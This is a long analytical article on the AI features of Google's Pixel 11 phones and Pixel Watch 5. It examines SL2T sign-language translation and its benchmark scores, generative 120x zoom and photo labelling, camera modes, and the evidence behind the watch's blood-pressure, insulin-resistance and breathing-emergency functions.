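Google researchers had been working on sign language translation for several years. YouTube-SL-25, a dataset from 2024, contains more than 3,000 hours of captioned video in over 25 sign languages. SL2T's training data is roughly 30 times larger. By 2024, Google researchers had found that pretraining on larger and more varied data substantially improved results on benchmarks in five sign languages.

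Google DeepMind mentions collecting data with Deaf partners, but does not say in its launch post how much of the 100,000 hours came from them, or how much of the signing is by native signers and how much by hearing interpreters. The mix of signers could affect whose signing the model translates most accurately.

### What a score of 70 means

Google DeepMind's main evidence for SL2T's quality is a score of 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a set of ASL videos with known English translations. Tanzer created the benchmark at Google and is also on the core team that developed SL2T, so the company's best reported result is on a test it designed. However, the benchmark is public and two years older than the model.

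Tanzer took English sentences from a translation benchmark that draws on Wikipedia and hired five Certified Deaf Interpreters to sign them on video. These interpreters are deaf or hard-of-hearing professionals with native or near-native fluency, and they spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of recorded signing. The videos cover 1,749 sentences and last about seven and a half hours. To test a model, researchers have it translate the signing back into English and compare its translation with the original sentence.

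Google DeepMind reports the BLEURT score, which estimates how closely a translation matches the reference in meaning. The score comes from a separate neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. Unlike with BLEU, which matches words, a paraphrase can still score well. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

| Translator | BLEURT | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6 | 40 clips |
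| GPT-4o | 32.2 | The same 40 clips |
| Tanzer's model | 37.2 | No training on the benchmark |
| Tanzer's model, given the preceding text | 43.4 | Extra training on other clips of the same signers |
| Deaf human translator | 64.6 | The same 40 clips as GPT-4o |
| SL2T | 70 | No training on the benchmark |

A score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences or words are correct. GPT-4o scored 32.2 even though Tanzer found that it had virtually no understanding of ASL. Fluent English with the wrong content can apparently earn about 30 points, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. Even a good translation falls well short of 100. The human translator's work looked good to Tanzer but scored only 64.6, partly because sentences naturally change when translated from English to ASL and back.

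An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model could score 70 by rewording every sentence slightly, or by translating most sentences very well and reversing the meaning of a few. The second kind of model would be much more dangerous to rely on.

SL2T's improvement over earlier systems is still large. Wizwand's leaderboard *Sign Language Translation on FLEURS ASL (test)* lists earlier scores between 38.3 and 45.4, and small differences in testing can't explain a rise of about 25 points. However, the general-purpose models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so their scores don't show how SL2T compares with current ones.

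The comparison does not show that SL2T is better than a Deaf translator. The human score comes from one person's translations of 40 sentences, and Tanzer warns that such a small sample may not represent the whole benchmark. The person also made reasonable errors, such as reading "6,500" as "2,500" because the camera angle hid some of the signer's fingers. A model that has learned to write like Wikipedia may also match a Wikipedia sentence more closely than a person who writes plainly.

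Tanzer adds that the Wikipedia sentences may be in models' English training data. A model could then reproduce a sentence it had partly memorised. The five examples that Google DeepMind published reword the originals quite freely, which suggests that SL2T is translating, but five examples chosen by the developer can't rule out memorisation.

The benchmark is also easier than a phone conversation in some ways. The interpreters signed prepared sentences in front of clean backgrounds. The benchmark has no dialogues, few sentences with "I" or "you", and hardly any topics specific to Deaf life. A user on a train might sign one-handed, in the middle of a conversation, about people whose names the model was not trained on. Google DeepMind worked on support for one-handed signing and for left-handed signers, who make up roughly 10% of signers, but its launch post gives no scores for either.

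*Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the usual scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference, not whether a deaf user would understand or accept it.

### Errors in Google's own examples

Google DeepMind published some of SL2T's mistakes along with its successes. One benchmark sentence describes a feathered, warm-blooded "bird of prey" that people believed had walked upright, with claws like a Velociraptor. SL2T translated this as a creature that "eats grey" and walks on two legs like a velociraptor.

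Google DeepMind attributes the "grey" error to rapid fingerspelling, in which a signer spells out a word with one handshape per letter. The interpreter apparently expressed "bird of prey" as an animal that eats prey, fingerspelling "prey", and SL2T got one of the four letters wrong. The reference to eating should have helped SL2T choose "prey" over "grey".

Context helps much less with names, which signers often fingerspell. If a model read each letter correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a ten-letter surname right only about 74% of the time (0.97^10). A reader who didn't know the person would have no way to spot the error.

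The same sentence also leaves out the claws, a mistake that is harder to notice. Google DeepMind attributes the omission to a classifier, so the interpreter probably showed the claws with the shape of the hands. Most readers would notice that "eats grey" is wrong, but they couldn't tell from the English that a detail is missing. To catch the omission, the signer would have to compare the text with what they had meant to say.

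In the original text of the second example, games "kicked off at 10:00am" in great weather, apart from some drizzle. SL2T put the whole description in the present tense, writing that the games "start at 10 a.m."

English verbs have to show tense, but ASL signers usually establish the time once, with a sign such as "yesterday", and don't repeat it. If a clip doesn't include that sign, the translator has to guess the tense. A reader of the benchmark would still get the general idea from a wrong guess, but a friend who received "Games start at 10 a.m." as a message might turn up for a match that had already finished.

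More context should reduce this kind of error. In Tanzer's experiments, giving the earlier model the preceding English text without extra training raised its BLEURT score only from 37.2 to 38.3. But the few sentences that depend on what came before could have improved much more than the average.

In another published example, SL2T produced a statement where the original had a question about whether the reader's great-grandchildren might one day stand on an alien world, "wondering about their ancient ancestors?" The interpreter may have signed it as a statement, or the model may have missed the facial expression that marked it as a question.

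### The limits in the impact report

Google DeepMind wrote an impact report on SL2T with the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee (AISLAC), a group of Deaf organisations and experts that the company set up. *Not What a Child Expressed* (Memon, Vo and colleagues, 2026) considers how the weaknesses listed in the report might affect children's safety. The left column below lists the weaknesses, and the right column gives invented examples of how each could change an ordinary message.

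| Weakness in the impact report | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Missed non-manual markers | "I'm not coming" becomes "I'm coming" |
| Signs with several meanings | The model picks the wrong one |
| Regional variants | A sign works for one user and fails for another |
| Weaker handling of space and classifiers | "She paid him" becomes "He paid her" |
| Guessed endings of fingerspelled names | "Christine" becomes "Christopher" |
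| Phrases completed too early | The text ends before the signer reaches the point |
| Hallucination | The message contains words that nobody signed |

Several of these errors still produce a grammatical English sentence. Memon and colleagues constructed an example to show how a score can miss them. In it, a child tells an AI assistant that a man from an online game keeps asking for the child's address, and that the child does not want to give it. A faulty translation reverses the refusal but scores 0.83 on a measure of word overlap, while a faithful paraphrase scores 0.63. BLEURT recognises paraphrases better than a word-overlap measure does, but it can also have trouble detecting a single missing "not".

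SL2T shows text while the user is still signing, so it has to choose a translation before the sentence is over. This causes it to complete phrases early, a problem similar to the one Live Translate has with German verbs.

SL2T also processes each 60-second clip separately, without the history of the conversation. If the signer mentioned "yesterday" or assigned a friend to a spot on the left two minutes ago, SL2T may no longer have that information. In longer conversations, the tense could therefore be missing, as in Google DeepMind's example, even when the signer has made the time clear.

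Google's main safeguard is that the user can edit the English before sending it. The impact report acknowledges that this "presumes that the user possesses functional English literacy". Deaf people's reading skills vary widely, as Google DeepMind notes. People who find written English difficult could benefit most from the feature, but they are also the least able to catch its mistakes. Translating the draft back into ASL would let them check it in their own language. Google DeepMind says it is working on generating sign language, but SL2T produces only text.

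Children are a particular concern because Google neither trained nor formally tested SL2T on signers under 18. A signing child can use it to talk to Gemini, and the filters that Google applies to children's accounts would screen the translation rather than the child's signing. Memon and colleagues found no public evaluation of SL2T and these filters together. They propose testing the combination with 24 to 36 invented scenarios, signed by adults, but have not yet run the test. Nobody has shown that a translation error has harmed a child by causing these filters to fail.

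These limits explain the restriction quoted in the title of Glenn's *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (2026), published in the language-industry publication Slator. Now Toronto also reported Google's position that the tool should not replace qualified interpreters in high-stakes settings. Ordering coffee is a reasonable use, since a customer who gets the wrong drink can point at the right one. In a medical appointment, a "not" missing from the translation could lead to the wrong treatment, and the patient might never see the error.

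### What Deaf people want from the technology

According to Google, Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee, conceived the project, and Deaf partners, testers and experts helped collect data and judge the results. Google DeepMind says testers found signing faster, more natural and "more delightful" than typing in English. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the launch post doesn't give the number of testers or explain how the team measured speed.

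The impact report is more open about errors than product announcements tend to be, which suggests that the advisory committee has had some effect. Google DeepMind says the committee directly influences its development priorities, but does not say whether the committee can delay or stop a release, which would be a better measure of its power.

Independent testing is scarce. The video that Keverenge described in September came from a Reddit user and showed text keeping pace with the signing, which is useful evidence about speed. To judge accuracy, someone fluent in ASL would have to compare the English with the signing, and Keverenge's article doesn't include such a comparison.

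Views outside the company are more mixed, although most of the research is about sign language technology in general, not the Pixel 11. *Sign Language AI and SignGemma* (2025), by the Australian Deaf organisation Deaf Connect, reported divided reactions to Google's announcement of SignGemma, an earlier ASL translation model. Past disappointments may be part of the reason. Tanzer describes exaggerated claims about progress as a common frustration for the Deaf community, and recalls seeing users declare that chatbots understood ASL when the translations were completely wrong.

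*U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, by Tran, Ladner and Bragg, describes a shortage of sign language interpreters and suggests that automatic translation could help when none is available. But the shortage could also lead people to the uses that Google advises against. Hospital staff who can't find an interpreter at night may be tempted to try a phone, particularly if it worked well at the reception desk.

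Some objections would remain even if accuracy improved. In *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting reported on a survey of people who use ASL interpreters. The findings gave almost equal weight to the quality of the technology and to social aspects, meaning the norms and habits of interacting with others. For example, a human interpreter can stop a conversation to clear up a misunderstanding, while SL2T produces its best guess. The group concluded that automated interpreting needs regulation.

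Sign-to-text dictation is easier to defend on these grounds than automated interpreting. A Deaf person who signs a web search would otherwise have typed it, not used an interpreter. Live Transcribe is closer to interpreting, because another person depends on the translation and may not know how often it is wrong.

Critics also ask whose signing the models learn from. In a discussion published by Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, Miako Villanueva asks whether the data for such tools includes varied, everyday ASL and reflects the diversity of deaf communities. Villanueva also wants deaf signers to make the decisions about the data. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on recordings of interpreters, whose signing deaf communities do not always consider good. FLEURS-ASL partly meets this criticism because all five of its interpreters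 are deaf, but it is a test set, so it doesn't affect what models learn in training.

*Cripping AI* would prioritize tools that directly benefit deaf people or help hearing people learn to sign, such as sign language dictionaries. Sign-to-text directly benefits deaf people but doesn't help hearing people learn to sign. A hearing person can use it to talk to a Deaf colleague without knowing any signs, which some Deaf people will welcome and others may regret.

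Atwell, Imai and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, emphasise that deaf and hard-of-hearing people around the world have many different cultures and perspectives. No committee or survey can represent them all. For example, a Deaf professional who writes English all day and an older signer who rarely does could reasonably disagree about the same feature.

### More phones in December 2026

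On 1 December, Google extended sign-to-text to "select Motorola, Samsung, and Pixel phones" (Schenck, 2026, *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter*). A phone needs both Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, but Google's word "select" leaves it unclear whether every phone that has both gets the feature.

The requirement probably reflects how Google groups its features more than what translation needs. The phone only has to track body points and send their coordinates to a large model on a server, while the memory requirement for Gemini Intelligence mainly concerns AI models that run on the phone. If this reasoning is right, Google could offer sign-to-text on much cheaper phones, which would matter to Deaf people who have no other reason to buy a flagship. Google DeepMind charges nothing extra for the feature and has promised more devices and languages, without giving dates.

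Schenck goes further than Google by recommending the feature to hearing people too, as an "on-demand ASL interpreter". SL2T translates only from ASL into English, so a hearing person can point the phone at a signer and read the translation but can't use it to reply in ASL. The signer also can't easily check the English if someone else is holding the phone.

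## AI in the camera

Sign-to-text uses the camera without sending a picture to Google's servers. Most of the Pixel 11's other new camera features produce pictures that people keep, and these features differ in how much of the picture the sensor recorded and how much a model added.

The new Camera Looks feature sets a photo's style, such as deeper contrast, while the phone processes the sensor data rather than adding a filter afterwards, according to a Verge article quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026). Circle to Search now works in the viewfinder. In Zack's example, a visitor to a botanical garden can point the camera at a flower and get planting tips.

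### Magic Capture

Magic Capture is available on all Pixel 11 phones. Android Central's *Magic Capture is the best camera feature in a decade* gives the fullest account of how it works:

1. The user selects Magic Capture in the camera app and taps the shutter button once.
2. The phone records a video and stores extra image data for the photos. SiliconANGLE gives the maximum length as two minutes.
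3. When the user taps stop, AI models search the frames for good expressions, movement and composition.
4. For each chosen moment, the phone merges several frames into one photo using HDR+, Google's method for reducing noise and keeping detail in bright and dark areas.
5. The phone can then crop, straighten or unblur the photo.
6. It saves the photos beside the video. The user can also go through the video and save other moments as photos.

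Zack says the models analyse "around 400" frames in a typical session. Android Authority's launch-day report, *Pixel 11's Magic Capture promises you'll never miss the shot* (2026), says the phone captures up to 500 frames before Gemini picks five photos and a video. The figures can both be right, since only the second is a maximum.

Neither figure covers every frame of a long recording. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames, so either a typical session lasts only about 13 seconds or the models process only a sample of the frames.

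The photos are much sharper than the video. Android Central measured the video at 1440 × 1080 pixels, or about 1.6 megapixels per frame, so a 12-megapixel photo can't be a simple copy of a video frame. Android Authority reported at launch that clips would be 4K, but later testers did not get that resolution. 9to5Google's *Pixel 11’s Magic Capture perfectly solves a very modern parenting dilemma* also found skipped frames and jerky movement. Video Boost can enlarge and sharpen the clip, but the reviewer did not expect it to make mediocre video good.

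According to Google's *Stay present while taking pictures with Magic Capture on Pixel 11* (2026), users have to opt in to the automatic edits, but Android Central found cropping and rotation switched on by default. The phone had cropped Android Central's sample photo to 3820 × 2865 pixels, or 10.9 megapixels.

Android Central reports that the analysis never leaves the phone. Google mentions Gemini models, which would fit that report if the model is Gemini Nano, but Zack doesn't name the model.

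Reviewers liked Magic Capture more than almost anything else in the launch. 9to5Google's reviewer, a photographer and parent, recorded about a dozen videos and got at least one good photo from each. Even Tom's Guide's *The Pixel 11 is a swing-and-a-miss of a phone* called it useful. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the phone favours smiling faces turned towards the camera, interesting colours and action. It may therefore leave out a shot of a child concentrating on a drawing, which a parent who wanted it would have to find in the video.

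### Faster photos in the dark

In dim light, a camera sensor receives so little light that random variation shows up as grain. Night Sight, Google's low-light mode, takes several frames over a few seconds and merges them, which evens out the grain but blurs anything that moves. The user also has to hold the phone still.

Google claims that Instant Night Sight captures images up to 4.5 times faster, and a footnote gives the baseline as the "Pixel 10, Pixel 9, and Pixel 8 phone series". Google doesn't specify in the footnote which of these series the 4.5 figure is based on or how dark the scene was. Engadget's *Pixel 11 camera upgrades include Instant Night Sight and bigger sensors* puts the old capture time at three to five seconds, which a 4.5-fold speedup would reduce to about 0.7 to 1.1 seconds.

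Cutting the exposure to 1/4.5 of its length with the same lens and sensor would give the phone 22% of the light and make the grain about twice as strong relative to the picture (√4.5 ≈ 2.1). Boone and Rathi still promise the same quality, and credit the new image signal processor, redesigned software and improved sensors. Better noise removal probably makes up for much of the lost light, although part of the time saved could come from faster processing rather than a shorter exposure.

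PetaPixel's review supports the claim. The reviewer found low-light quality very similar to last year's and processing noticeably faster, but did not publish timings.

Only the Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have the instant version, although Engadget reported at launch that all the new phones had it. Google says the Fold doesn't have it because it lacks the upgraded image processor (Simons, 2026, *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?*). The regular Pixel 11 has that processor, so its exclusion is harder to explain.

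### What 120x zoom measures

The Pixel 11 zooms to 30x and the two Pro phones to 120x. All three reach these levels by enlarging the middle of the picture from a 5x lens.

At zoom levels up to 30x, the phone uses what Google calls Super Zoom. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, it takes a burst of photos, and the natural shake of the user's hand shifts the camera slightly between frames. The merged picture can therefore contain more detail than a single frame. Beyond 30x, the Pro phones switch to Pro Zoom, in which generative AI rebuilds the picture "with new, detail-rich pixels".

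The sensor data show how little the camera has to work with. Google's specifications for the Pro phones list a 48-megapixel sensor behind the 5x lens. To get from 5x to 120x, the phone has to crop the picture by a factor of 24 in both width and height:

**48,000,000 ÷ (24 × 24) ≈ 83,000 pixels**

That is a picture of about 333 × 250 pixels, the size of a website thumbnail. If the finished photo has 12 megapixels, the Pixel's usual size, it contains about 144 pixels for each one the sensor measured. The table repeats the calculation for other settings, using Google's figure of 10.8 megapixels for the Pixel 11's telephoto camera.

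| Phone and zoom | Crop in each direction | Measured pixels | Output pixels per measured pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 11 Pro at 30x | 6 times | 1,330,000 | 9 |
| Pixel 11 at 30x | 6 times | 300,000 | 40 |
| Pixel 10 Pro at 100x | 20 times | 120,000 | 100 |
| Pixel 11 Pro at 120x | 24 times | 83,000 | 144 |

On a simple count, more than 99% of the pixels in a 120x photo have no measurement of their own. The measured pixels still fix the broad shapes and colours, and ordinary enlargement would fill the gaps by blending neighbouring pixels, so the model doesn't invent 99% of the scene. It does supply most of the fine texture and sharp edges. Pro Zoom also captures several frames, which adds measurements, but merging them can't recover detail finer than the lens resolves.

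Zooming to 120x instead of 100x leaves about 30% fewer measured pixels, so the model has more to fill in. The new telephoto sensor is larger and collects more light, which makes each measurement less noisy but doesn't add pixels.

### What Google discloses about the zoom model

Google has described the model in the Pixel 10 Pro more fully than its successor. *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* calls the Pixel 10 Pro's model a "single-step diffusion model" that runs on the phone in seconds. A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean ones by training on many pictures. Most take many steps to clean up an image, but a single-step model needs only one, which makes it practical on a phone.

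The model learns from its training what fur, brick and leaves usually look like up close. It can draw convincing fur on a brown, deer-shaped blur, but the individual hairs are a guess. Google acknowledges that the process extrapolates "details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own".

For the Pixel 11 Pro, Boone and Rathi mention only "our latest imaging models" and warn in a footnote that results at up to 120x zoom may vary. Google's launch post and its two zoom pages don't give the model's size, its training data or any measure of how often the added detail is wrong.

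PetaPixel reports that the model sharpens animals and objects but, by design, not people. A distant person therefore stays blurry, which is better than giving them a sharp but invented face.

### Where the added detail is wrong

Bhutani (2026) ran the fullest test of the new zoom, photographing buildings, signs and small objects for a week for *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*. Testers had also compared the Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom photos with the real subjects. One, in Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*, photographed the Moon with both the phone and a telescope.

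| Subject | Phone | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign on a distant building, good light | Pixel 11 Pro XL | Readable, with over-sharpened letters | Bhutani |
| Window panes in the same building | Pixel 11 Pro XL | A faint pattern that did not exist | Bhutani |
| Carving on a 500-year-old step well | Pixel 11 Pro XL | Grooves and texture easy to make out | Bhutani |
| Print on a can across a dim room | Pixel 11 Pro | Gibberish | Bhutani |
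| Stain on a hotel wall | Pixel 10 Pro | Kept its shape and colour | Android Authority |
| The Moon | Pixel 10 Pro XL | Convincing craters, not all accurate | Tom's Guide |

Text is difficult because a small mark can change its meaning. A character that is four measured pixels tall becomes 48 pixels tall in the finished photo, and at four pixels an "8" and a "B" look much the same. A clear but wrong digit on a number plate would be worse than gibberish, because a viewer couldn't tell from the photo that it was wrong.

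The 5x lens has a 23-degree field of view and the Moon is about half a degree wide, so the Moon's image is roughly 220 pixels wide on the sensor at any zoom setting. Each pixel spans about 16 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The camera can record the large dark plains, but a crater 10 kilometres wide is smaller than one pixel, so any sharp rim around it in the photo comes from the model.

### Comparisons with other phones

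Android Central's *Google Pixel 11 Pro camera review* compared the phone with Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max and the Honor Magic 8 Pro. At 1x, the Pixel kept a brick wall's texture, which the iPhone smoothed away. In telephoto shots, the Pixel usually captured more detail than the iPhone but less than the Honor, which has a larger telephoto sensor.

Honor also uses generative AI for long zoom. In 120x shots of the same building, the Honor produced a more believable roof, while the Pixel did better on other parts. The two phones added different details, so at least some of those details were wrong.

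The two reviews disagree about portrait mode, which blurs the background behind a person. Android Central saw a dramatic improvement over the Pixel 10 Pro's messy edges, while PetaPixel found the results very similar to last year's. They agree that the new telephoto camera is better, and that some Chinese phones still take better pictures. PetaPixel recommends the Xiaomi 17 Ultra to buyers who care most about photography and can get one.

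### Is it still a photograph?

Simons describes a picture taken at 100x zoom as "effectively generated" and only based on a real scene. AppleInsider, a site about Apple products, made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that Apple's software adjusts only what the camera has captured and doesn't create pixels from data outside the shot.

Isaac Reynolds, who leads Google's Pixel camera team, rejects this distinction. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," he told The Verge in an interview reproduced in *Google pixel 10 pro res zoom ai*. Artifacts are flaws that processing adds to a picture.

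Reynolds is right that cameras have long filled in what they did not measure. Each pixel on an ordinary colour sensor records only red, green or blue, and software calculates the other two values from neighbouring pixels. Processing can also remove real detail, as the iPhone did with the bricks. But those calculations use measurements from the same scene, while the zoom model also uses what it learned from other pictures. Its flaws are also harder to spot. Viewers can tell that a blurry window wasn't captured clearly, but Bhutani's patterned panes looked like real details of the building.

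How much invented detail matters depends on what the photo is for. A few made-up feathers hardly matter to someone who wants a nice picture of an egret, but they would make it poor evidence for a birdwatcher trying to tell two similar species apart by their markings.

### How Google labels the pictures

Google addresses the problem of evidence with Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how a picture was made. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains the version introduced with the Pixel 10. When the camera saves a JPEG photo, it attaches this record and signs it with a cryptographic key stored in the phone's security chip. If someone later changes the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. The phone uses each key for only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link an anonymous photo to others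 by the same person.

The camera signs all JPEG photos, including those made without generative AI. Lynch and Hanna say the reason is that when only AI pictures carry labels, people assume every unlabelled picture is genuine. Researchers call this the implied truth effect.

Google Photos labels ordinary pictures "Media captured with a camera" and those altered by generative AI "Edited with AI tools". The Verge reported that zoom pictures from the Pixel 10 Pro get the AI label. The label doesn't show which parts AI generated, so a photo with one lamp post erased can have the same label as a 120x zoom picture in which AI generated most of the fine detail.

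The label is also easy to miss. Google's help page tells users to open a photo's "About" panel and scroll to "How this was made", which isn't available in the web version of Google Photos. The page also says that Content Credentials don't tell users whether a photo is real or fake. A screenshot of the photo wouldn't normally include the record.

In late August, Pixel 11 Pro owners posted very sharp pictures of a partial lunar eclipse, and many believed that the detail came from the camera alone, according to Droid Life. Other members of a Pixel forum on Reddit corrected them and mocked them for days.

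## Health monitoring and Gemini on the Pixel Watch 5

The Pixel Watch 5's new health functions use AI to estimate what its sensors can't measure directly. The watch reports trends in blood pressure without an inflatable cuff and in insulin resistance without a blood sample. Another new function, Breathing Emergency Detection, can call for help if the wearer stops breathing.

### Gemini on the wrist

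Gemini Intelligence on the watch consists mainly of suggestions, such as a dinner time from the calendar, which the wearer can send with a double pinch, according to Shah. At a Glance shows boarding passes and the remaining stops on a commute. Shah writes that the suggestions turn "complex, multi-step tasks" into one tap, but the dinner example is a calendar lookup. Shah's post doesn't mention Gemini operating other apps from the watch.

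The wearer can also lift their wrist and speak to Gemini. Shah says on-device AI handles "core actions" even when the watch is offline, but according to a footnote, the feature needs an internet connection and a paired device with the Gemini app. Shah doesn't list the actions that work offline, but both statements could be true if the watch sets timers by itself and needs a connection to find a reservation in Gmail.

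The health functions depend on the phone too. The monthly trends appear in the Google Health app, and a watch without its own mobile connection needs the phone to make an emergency call. Google Health Coach, an AI adviser that explains the results, requires a paid subscription and an internet connection.

### Blood pressure trends

The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. This method is called photoplethysmography (PPG). The shape of the pulse wave contains some information about blood pressure because stiff arteries and blood pressure drugs both change that shape.

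Thng (2026), in *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features on Pixel and Fitbit*, says that the function uses pulse and motion data and needs no calibration with a cuff. It builds on a Google model called WavesFM, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WavesFM*, describe. The model works in stages:

1. It converts each 15-second stretch of pulse and motion data into a set of numbers.
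2. It averages these numbers over five-minute blocks, of which there are 2,016 in a week.
3. It looks for patterns across the week, such as differences between day and night.
4. A simple statistical model uses the result to estimate, for example, how likely the wearer is to have high blood pressure.

The app shows the wearer a monthly summary that highlights notable shifts, rather than these details or a blood pressure reading such as 120/80. Thng suggests confirming a rise with a home blood pressure monitor or talking to a health professional.

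Cao and colleagues tested WavesFM on data from 11,736 people in the Fitbit Hypertension Study, setting aside 15% of them for the final test. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with a condition than to a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. For high blood pressure, WavesFM had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.689 for a model that used only age, sex and body mass index, so the weeks of sensor data added only a little.

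They also report a partial score for false-alarm rates of up to 10%. On the usual scaling, it means that the model would find about 23% of people with high blood pressure, on average, across that range. The figure for age, sex and body mass index alone is about 16%.

The reference measurement is a bigger problem, because the study relied on a questionnaire asking participants whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure would have answered no, so the study would have counted them as healthy. Yet these are the people Google wants to reach, since Thng says six in ten people don't realise when their blood pressure has risen.

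The model may also be partly detecting treatment. It was better at identifying people who took calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug, than at identifying those with high blood pressure (0.801 against 0.739).

Thng says Google validated every function against "gold-standard" devices, and mentions a Fitbit hypertension study for this function. But the post includes no comparison with cuff readings, which would be the most useful evidence. Estimating a blood pressure reading is harder. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion on a Google Pixel Watch* (2026) attempted it by adding an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to the pulse data.

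### Insulin resistance trends

In insulin resistance, the body's cells respond poorly to insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. It often precedes type 2 diabetes. Researchers commonly estimate it from a fasting blood sample, using a measure called HOMA-IR:

**HOMA-IR = fasting insulin (µU/mL) × fasting glucose (mmol/L) ÷ 22.5**

A person with an insulin level of 9 and a glucose level of 5 has a HOMA-IR of 2. If their body later needs twice as much insulin to keep glucose at 5, their HOMA-IR rises to 4, but a glucose test alone would not show the change.

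The watch relies on signs that tend to accompany insulin resistance rather than measuring either substance. In Google's research, resting heart rate was especially informative, followed by daily steps and sleep, according to Science News' *Smartwatch data can be used to assess early diabetes risk*.

That research is the best evidence for any of the three functions. *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* (Metwally, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with HOMA-IR in 1,165 people and then tested the method on a separate group of 72. *Nature* published it in March 2026. The table applies the main results to 1,000 people, assuming 250 of them have insulin resistance.

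| | Wearable data and demographics | With routine blood tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 16% |
| Correctly flagged | 150 | 190 |
| Missed | 100 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 120 |

Google advertises that the watch function works without a blood sample, so the first column applies. In this example, half of the people flagged don't have insulin resistance.

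Science News quotes Giorgio Quer of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, who was not involved in the study, as saying that it makes "a compelling case" that wearables collect substantial metabolic information. He was commenting on the research, which appeared months before the watch function.

The function itself uses a newer model. Thng says the model was trained on over a trillion minutes of data from 5 million users, which matches SensorFM, the model in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives the total as two billion hours, which is only 120 billion minutes, so the larger figure may come from counting several sensor signals separately.

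SensorFM uses one-minute summaries of data from five types of sensor. It scored 0.761 for insulin resistance, on the same scale as WavesFM's 0.739 for high blood pressure. Its estimates of HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, had a 0.479 correlation with blood test results, so they accounted for about 23% of the variation between people (0.479²).

These results compare different people, while the watch reports changes in one person. A model can learn that people with a high resting heart rate tend to be more insulin resistant without being able to detect whether a particular wearer has become more resistant since last month. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that population-level models differ from individual forecasts, and call for more research on changes within a person. Researchers could test this directly by taking blood from the same people several months apart and checking whether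 the watch's trend moved in the same direction as the blood results. The evidence for blood pressure trends has the same limitation.

Monthly reports also create repeated chances for a false alarm. If random variation produced a worrying shift in 5% of reports, a healthy wearer would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12).

Google's researchers and its product team describe the technology differently. In *Insulin resistance prediction from wearables and routine blood biomarkers*, Metwally and Heydari (2025) present their method as a way to screen for diabetes risk, and Narayanswamy and colleagues say that SensorFM's predictions are intended for screening. But Thng says in footnotes that the watch function is "not a prescreener for diabetes" and that nobody should use it to adjust medication.

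### Breathing Emergency Detection

Breathing Emergency Detection looks for a sudden, severe drop in blood oxygen, which can follow an overdose, choking or severe pneumonia. Rudrapatna and Gadh (2026), in *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing*, explain what happens after the wearer turns it on:

1. An algorithm analyses signals from the heart rate, motion and altitude sensors.
2. It checks that the wearer is barely moving, is not changing altitude quickly, and has not been asleep for more than 30 minutes.
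3. If it detects an emergency, the watch vibrates strongly and shows a full-screen alert.
4. If the wearer doesn't dismiss the alert, the watch sounds an alarm and starts a 30-second countdown.
5. If there is still no response, the watch or phone calls the emergency services. An automated voice explains the situation and gives the wearer's location.
6. The wearer's emergency contacts, if there are any, receive a message.

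The altitude check is probably there because blood oxygen falls when a person climbs a mountain or flies. The sleep limit reduces false alarms from sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night, but it also prevents the function from helping someone who stops breathing after several hours of sleep.

Google excludes several groups with a higher risk of breathing problems, including people with heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or sickle cell anaemia. It also excludes pregnant users, and the function does not replace an oxygen monitor for people taking opioids. Obesity, wrist tattoos and poor blood flow to the skin can affect how well the function works.

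Google tested the detector in specialised laboratories that can safely lower volunteers' oxygen levels, as researcher Jake Sunshine explained in Tom's Guide's *Google PM says the Pixel Watch 5 is like an 'airbag on your wrist'* (2026). Rudrapatna and Gadh add that Google checked for false alarms in "hundreds of thousands of hours" of real-world data. They do not give the number of volunteers, the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, and they cite no published study. An error in this function could matter more than an error in the other two, and outsiders have less evidence for judging it.

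### False calls among a million wearers

Google has published more about Loss of Pulse Detection, an older emergency feature that it introduced on the Pixel Watch 3. The watch checks for a pulse once a second and turns on more sensors if it can't find one, according to Engadget's *Google is rolling out Pixel Watch 3's 'loss of pulse detection' feature*.

Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, estimate that between half and three quarters of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen without a witness. Their team's paper in *Nature* reported a sensitivity of 67% in tests that simulated an arrest by stopping blood flow to volunteers' arms. It also reported one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of wear.

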